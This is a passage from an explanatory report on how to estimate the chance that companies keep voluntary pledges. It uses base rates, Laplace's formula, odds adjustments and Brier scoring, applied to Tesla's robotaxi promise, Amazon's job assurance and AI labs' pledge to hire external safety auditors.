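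Pledges that were expensive to keep but easy to check help separate the effects of cost and ease of checking. Companies mostly missed the dates they set for driverless vehicles, which were pledges of this kind, and this suggests that cost matters more. But they missed them largely because the technology was not ready, which checking could not have changed. The missed dates are therefore weak evidence of what a company does when it can keep an expensive promise but would rather not.

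Pledges that are easy to keep but that nobody can check would also be useful evidence, though their outcomes are unknown. If an AI lab promised to share safety information with its rivals and did so privately, no outsider could count the pledge as kept. The emissions study has the same gap, so the share of pledges kept could be anywhere from 61% to 92%, depending on what the companies that didn't report their results did.

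The table also has only 13 cases, fewer than the 16 combinations that the four factors would form even if each could only be high or low. Several cases involve the same companies, so they are not independent. Most of the pledges are famous, often because they failed. Changing a single judgement, such as whether OpenAI halted work on its Critical model, would noticeably change the results for AI labs.

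The finding about cost has the best support from outside the table, since emissions targets also failed or lapsed more often in industries where cutting emissions is hard. The evidence that verification needs to be combined with a penalty comes mainly from the game and from a few programmes that differed in many other ways. There is almost no evidence on how competition affects AI labs' limits except from the labs themselves.

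## How to calculate a discount for a new pledge

The evidence on voluntary pledges is too thin to give an exact probability that a company will keep a new one, but it can rule out many bad guesses. An assessor can start with how often companies keep comparable pledges, adjust that rate for the company's own record and the features of the new pledge, and then work out what the result means for a particular decision. A 40% discount means the pledge counts for 60% of what it would be worth if it were certain to be kept.

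### Choosing a base rate

Reference class forecasting means predicting how a project will turn out from the results of similar projects instead of from its own plan. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Kahneman was then on a team writing a school textbook in Israel, and its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. When he asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this when he made his own optimistic guess. The team finished eight years later.

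Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for large building projects, described mainly in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. Researchers have used the procedure mostly for costs, schedules and traffic, so applying it to corporate pledges is largely untested.

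The largest reference class available is the 1,041 corporate emissions targets for 2020. If every lapsed target counts as missed, companies met 61% of the targets, which is the lowest estimate. If companies missed 63.2% of the lapsed targets, they met about 72% of all the targets. An assessor should state which assumption the base rate uses. Leaving out the lapsed targets gives 88%, which is too generous for a new pledge because it might lapse too.

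The choice of reference class can affect the discount more than any later step. The base rate is 100% for the carmakers' braking pledge on light vehicles, 46% for the AI companies that still had to write a safety framework after the Seoul summit, and 10% for the prominent promises about driverless vehicles. Anyone who wants to defend or attack a company can find a class that suits them, so it is best to choose one before calculating the discount, then repeat the calculation with a second class. If the results are far apart, the discount is uncertain.

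### Adding the company's own record

Most companies have made only a handful of comparable pledges. Taken literally, a company that has kept none of six has a 0% chance of keeping the seventh, and a company that has kept its only pledge is certain to keep the next. A formula from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids both mistakes:

estimated chance = (pledges kept + 1) ÷ (pledges made + 2)

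Keeping none of six pledges gives 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%, and keeping one of one gives 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. The formula in effect adds one imaginary kept pledge and one imaginary broken one to the record, and these matter less as the real record grows. It is exactly right if the assessor considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before seeing the record.

With no record at all, the formula gives 50%. An assessor who already has a base rate can do better by replacing the imaginary pledges with it:

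estimated chance = (pledges kept + 2 × base rate) ÷ (pledges made + 2)

With a base rate of 72%, a record of zero out of six now gives 18%. The weight of 2 is a choice, and someone who trusts the base rate more could use 5 in both places, which would give 33%.

The record should include only pledges of the same kind, since Tesla's success with automatic brakes does little to predict whether it will meet its launch dates. Overlapping pledges should count once, but a pledge with a new date counts as a new one. If a chief executive promises to reach ten cities by December and repeats the promise a month later, the two statements count as one pledge because the company can fail only once.

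### Adjusting for cost and outside checks

The next adjustment is for ways in which the pledge differs from a typical member of its class. It is easier to make in odds, which are the chance that the company keeps the pledge divided by the chance that it does not. A 72% chance is odds of 0.72 ÷ 0.28, or 2.57. The assessor multiplies the odds by a factor for each feature, then converts back:

chance = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

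Suppose no outsider can check whether a company is keeping its pledge, and keeping it would be expensive while rivals continue to automate. With a factor of 0.5 for the lack of outside checks and 0.3 for the cost, the starting odds of 2.57 fall to 2.57 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.39, or a 28% chance that the company keeps the pledge. With milder factors of 0.7 and 0.5, the odds are 0.90 and the chance is 47%.

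| Base rate | Starting odds | Factors 0.5 and 0.3 | Factors 0.7 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (AI companies after Seoul) | 0.86 | 11% | 23% |
| 61% (emissions, all lapsed targets missed) | 1.55 | 19% | 35% |
| 72% (emissions, 63.2% of lapsed targets missed) | 2.57 | 28% | 47% |

A factor of 0.5 means that the feature is half as common among kept pledges as among broken ones. Nobody has measured this for automation pledges, so the factors here are judgements. A factor can also be greater than 1. A pledge that costs little and whose results an outsider publishes every year, as with automatic brakes, might deserve a factor of 3, which would raise 72% to 89%.

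Multiplying the factors is strictly correct only if they are separate evidence, and these overlap. The expensive pledges in the previous section's table were often the ones that outsiders could not check, so applying both factors in full partly counts the same unfavourable evidence twice. Applying the cost factor alone gives 44%. The base rate may also already reflect some of that evidence, because the companies with emissions targets graded themselves. Both problems are reasons to use the milder factors.

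The result is a range, 28% to 47%, and even that assumes the emissions targets are the right reference class. Because the factors are guesses, reporting 28% alone would only make a hunch look scientific. The calculation still improves on a plain hunch because other people can see which guess they disagree with and change it.

### From a chance to a discount

A pledge that a company keeps late or in part is usually worth something, so the discount is smaller than the chance of failure:

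weight = chance of full and timely delivery + (chance of late delivery × its value) + (chance of partial delivery × its value)

discount = 1 − weight

Each outcome has a value from 0 to 1, which depends on who is relying on the pledge. Say a supplier promises a shop chain that its automated warehouse will open in June, and the chain puts the chances at 45% for June, 35% for later and 20% for never. If a late opening is worth 60% as much to the chain as a June opening, the weight is 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.66 and the discount is 34%. If the chain needs the space for one Christmas season only, and a late opening would miss it, a late opening is worth nothing and the discount is 55%.

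A safety limit that is only partly kept often has little value. If a lab protects its model weights in two of its three data centres, thieves can still steal them from the third.

An average is also the wrong tool for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to turn down another job because an employer has promised to keep a site open. The person should rely on the pledge only if:

chance > loss if it fails ÷ (gain if it holds + loss if it fails)

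A worker who would gain $3,000 by staying if the site remains open, but lose $9,000 if it closes, should stay only if the chance that the company keeps its pledge is above 75%. If the estimated chance is between 28% and 47%, the worker should take the other job, because the whole range is below 75%. The width of the range would affect the decision only if the 75% threshold fell inside it.

If a pledge has a target date, the assessor should also extend the promised period by the delay on similar promises. Companies predict a launch more accurately when it is close, so the assessor should not apply the delay from a three-year promise to a three-month one.

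### Tesla's promise of a dozen states

In April 2026 Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis would reach a dozen states by the end of the year. At the time they were in two, Texas and California.

The other companies in the vehicle section kept one of five dates, for which Laplace's formula gives 29%. Tesla had missed all six of its dates, counting the second one it set for its drive across the country. By the same formula, Tesla's record alone gives 12.5%, and combining it with the 29% gives 7%. The factors for cost and checking don't apply, since competition gives Tesla a reason to hurry and anyone can see whether a service has opened. A reasonable estimate in April was therefore 7% to 13%.

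By early December, with less than four weeks left, Florida was the only state Tesla had added. An assessor should now put the chance that Tesla keeps the pledge close to zero, because recent evidence about the pledge itself outweighs any base rate.

The promised period was about eight months. Multiplying it by Aurora's slip of about 1.5 gives 12 months, or April 2027, and multiplying it by the slip of about 4 on Tesla's 2019 promise gives 32 months, or December 2028. An investor can also give credit for partial delivery. If Tesla ends the year in three states, it will have added one of the ten it needed. With credit for that tenth, the weight in April would have been about 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.19, a discount of roughly 80%.

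The promise is even less reliable for any particular state. Musk did not name the dozen states, and if Tesla had added ten of the other 48 at random, each would have had a 21% chance of being chosen. Multiplying that by a 10% chance that Tesla would keep the promise gives about 2%. If a city in one of those 48 states was planning to cancel an evening bus route in 2027 because it expected robotaxis, it should instead renew the bus contract through 2028, with an option to end it early.

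### Amazon's assurance about its workers

Amazon's assurance that robots will not replace long-serving workers has no end date, so an assessor has to supply one. For a worker at the Stone Mountain warehouse near Atlanta, a useful version is that through the end of 2029, Amazon will not lay off permanent staff there because of robots.

No one has collected enough jobs assurances to form a reference class, so the emissions targets have to serve as a poor substitute. Outsiders would struggle to check Amazon's assurance, but keeping it should cost the company fairly little, since it plans to shrink the site through attrition. Applying only the factor for checking, which multiplies the odds implied by the 72% base rate by 0.5 or 0.7, gives a 56% to 64% chance that Amazon keeps its word.

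The chance that Amazon breaks the assurance is 36% to 44%, but the chance that a particular worker loses their job is much lower. If Amazon broke it by cutting the full 1,200 of the site's 4,000 jobs through layoffs, each worker would have a 30% chance of losing their job, so each worker's overall risk is about 11% to 13%. That risk is too low to justify resigning now, but it does justify saving more or applying for Amazon's robot maintenance apprenticeship while places are available.

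People looking for work should disregard the assurance, because it never covered them. Someone near Stone Mountain who has been waiting for vacancies should apply elsewhere. If the county is forecasting tax revenue from the site, it should use 2,800 permanent jobs as its main case and 4,000 as its optimistic case.

### The promise to hire an auditor

Under the Joint Commitment, each of the six signatories is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The September text describes the auditor's job slightly differently, as assessing whether the company's controls are working. Hiring the auditor and completing the assessment therefore need separate estimates.

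Five of the six signatories had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and all but xAI met the deadline, so Laplace's formula gives a chance of 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. That may be too high, because three of the four that met the deadline had published their frameworks before making the promise. But hiring a firm is cheap and the White House is paying attention, which might justify doubling the odds and so raising the chance to 83%.

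These figures are for one company. If the six companies decided independently, the chance that all of them hire an auditor in time would be 13% to 33%. The real chance is higher because they face the same political pressure, but a headline about "the labs" can still be wrong if just one company misses the deadline.

The assessment itself is harder to count on. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could judge controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules.

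Companies may also restrict what auditors can publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarises a Reuters report that both labs had tried to control what independent evaluators publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. It is reasonable to withhold details of how to break into a system, but a lab with the power to do so can also remove embarrassing findings, and readers can't tell which it has removed. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

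The accord is stronger on what happens inside the company. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it makes both the internal team and the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes problems that are uncovered. A report that identifies problems should therefore lead to fixes, if the committee does its job.

An independent assessment that covers the main risks is hard for outsiders to check and could be expensive if it delays a model. Applying the factors for both features to the starting 72% gives 28% to 47%. Multiplying that range by the chance that the company hires an auditor at all gives about 20% to 39% for each company.

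A hospital choosing an AI supplier in January 2027 should therefore not treat the announcement of an auditor as evidence that the supplier's controls work. It could delay the most sensitive uses, or make the contract conditional on seeing the auditor's findings. A legislator considering withdrawing a compulsory audit bill because of the accord should wait at least until the first reports appear.

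### What to ask a company for

Customers, unions and local governments sometimes have enough bargaining power to improve a pledge before they rely on it. Five terms are worth asking for.

| Term | From Amazon, for Stone Mountain | From an AI lab, for its audit |
|---|---|---|
| A number | At least 4,000 permanent jobs | A list of the models and controls the auditor will examine |
| A date | Until 31 December 2030 | A published summary by 30 June 2027 |
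| An outside checker | The county inspects payroll records each year | An auditor that did not design the controls and discloses its other business with the lab |
| A stated penalty | A fixed repayment for each missing job | Customers may cancel without charge |
| Notice of changes | 90 days' written notice to staff and the county | 90 days' public notice, with the old and new wording |

For audits, Desai would add published methods, minimum qualifications for assessors and independent review of their work. The audit report should also explain what the auditor left out. One audit is not enough for systems that change every few months. A new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC includes quarterly retesting.

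Each term should change the calculation. In the earlier example, a credible outside checker would remove the factor of 0.5 and raise the chance from 28% to 44%. Checks and penalties work only together, so a buyer who can get just one more term should ask for whichever of the two is missing.

A refusal is also useful information, though it doesn't prove bad faith. Lawyers often advise against any fixed penalty, and small firms may be unable to afford an audit. Asking which of the five terms the company would accept may reveal the most. If it offers a number and a date but won't let anybody check them, outsiders would have to take its word that it kept the pledge, which is the point in doubt.

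### Watching for edited and lapsed pledges

After a pledge is recorded, someone has to keep checking whether it still appears in the company's statements. Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a target for 2020 that was missing from its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service. The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Someone who read only the latest statements would have seen these ambitious targets but no sign of the one it had missed.

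The assessor should therefore keep the old pledge open until the company reports a result, whatever it promises next. It helps to put three dates in a calendar: the halfway point, the deadline, and the day the company's next annual report is due. On each date, the assessor compares the current page with the saved copy and searches for the original number. If the first report after the deadline leaves out the result, the assessor can write to the company and, if it doesn't answer within, say, 30 days, record the pledge as lapsed.

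The audit promise will need more care than most. Duball calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so a search for one name will miss documents that use the other. President Trump published the text on Truth Social, and the White House released the deadlines on X, as Stan reports. Posts are easy to delete, and the government has no duty to keep them online if it loses interest in the accord.

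### Scoring the forecasts

An assessor who never checks old estimates can't know whether the adjustments help. Each estimate needs a dated record of the pledge's wording, the restated claim, the base rate, the factors, the range and the date when the assessor will grade the outcome. The record also needs a single best guess, because a range is hard to score.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

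Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the company kept the pledge and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The best test is to compare the adjusted estimates with the plain base rate. Suppose an assessor gives ten expensive, unchecked pledges a 28% chance each, while a colleague gives each the unadjusted 72%. If companies keep three of the ten, the assessor's Brier score is 0.21 and the colleague's is 0.39, where lower is better. If they keep seven, the scores are reversed, and the assessor should use milder factors or none.

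The score has to account for lapsed pledges, or the assessor will be testing the method only on companies that report their results. The simplest rule is to count lapsed pledges as missed, then recalculate the score without them and publish both scores.

Ten pledges are too few to show much about how often companies keep their pledges. If the true rate is 30%, companies will keep between one and five out of ten about 92% of the time, and five is also the most likely result if the true rate is 50%. A single assessor might need a decade to collect enough outcomes, but several could do it much sooner by pooling theirs, if they agreed on the outcome scale and wrote down their forecasts before the deadlines.
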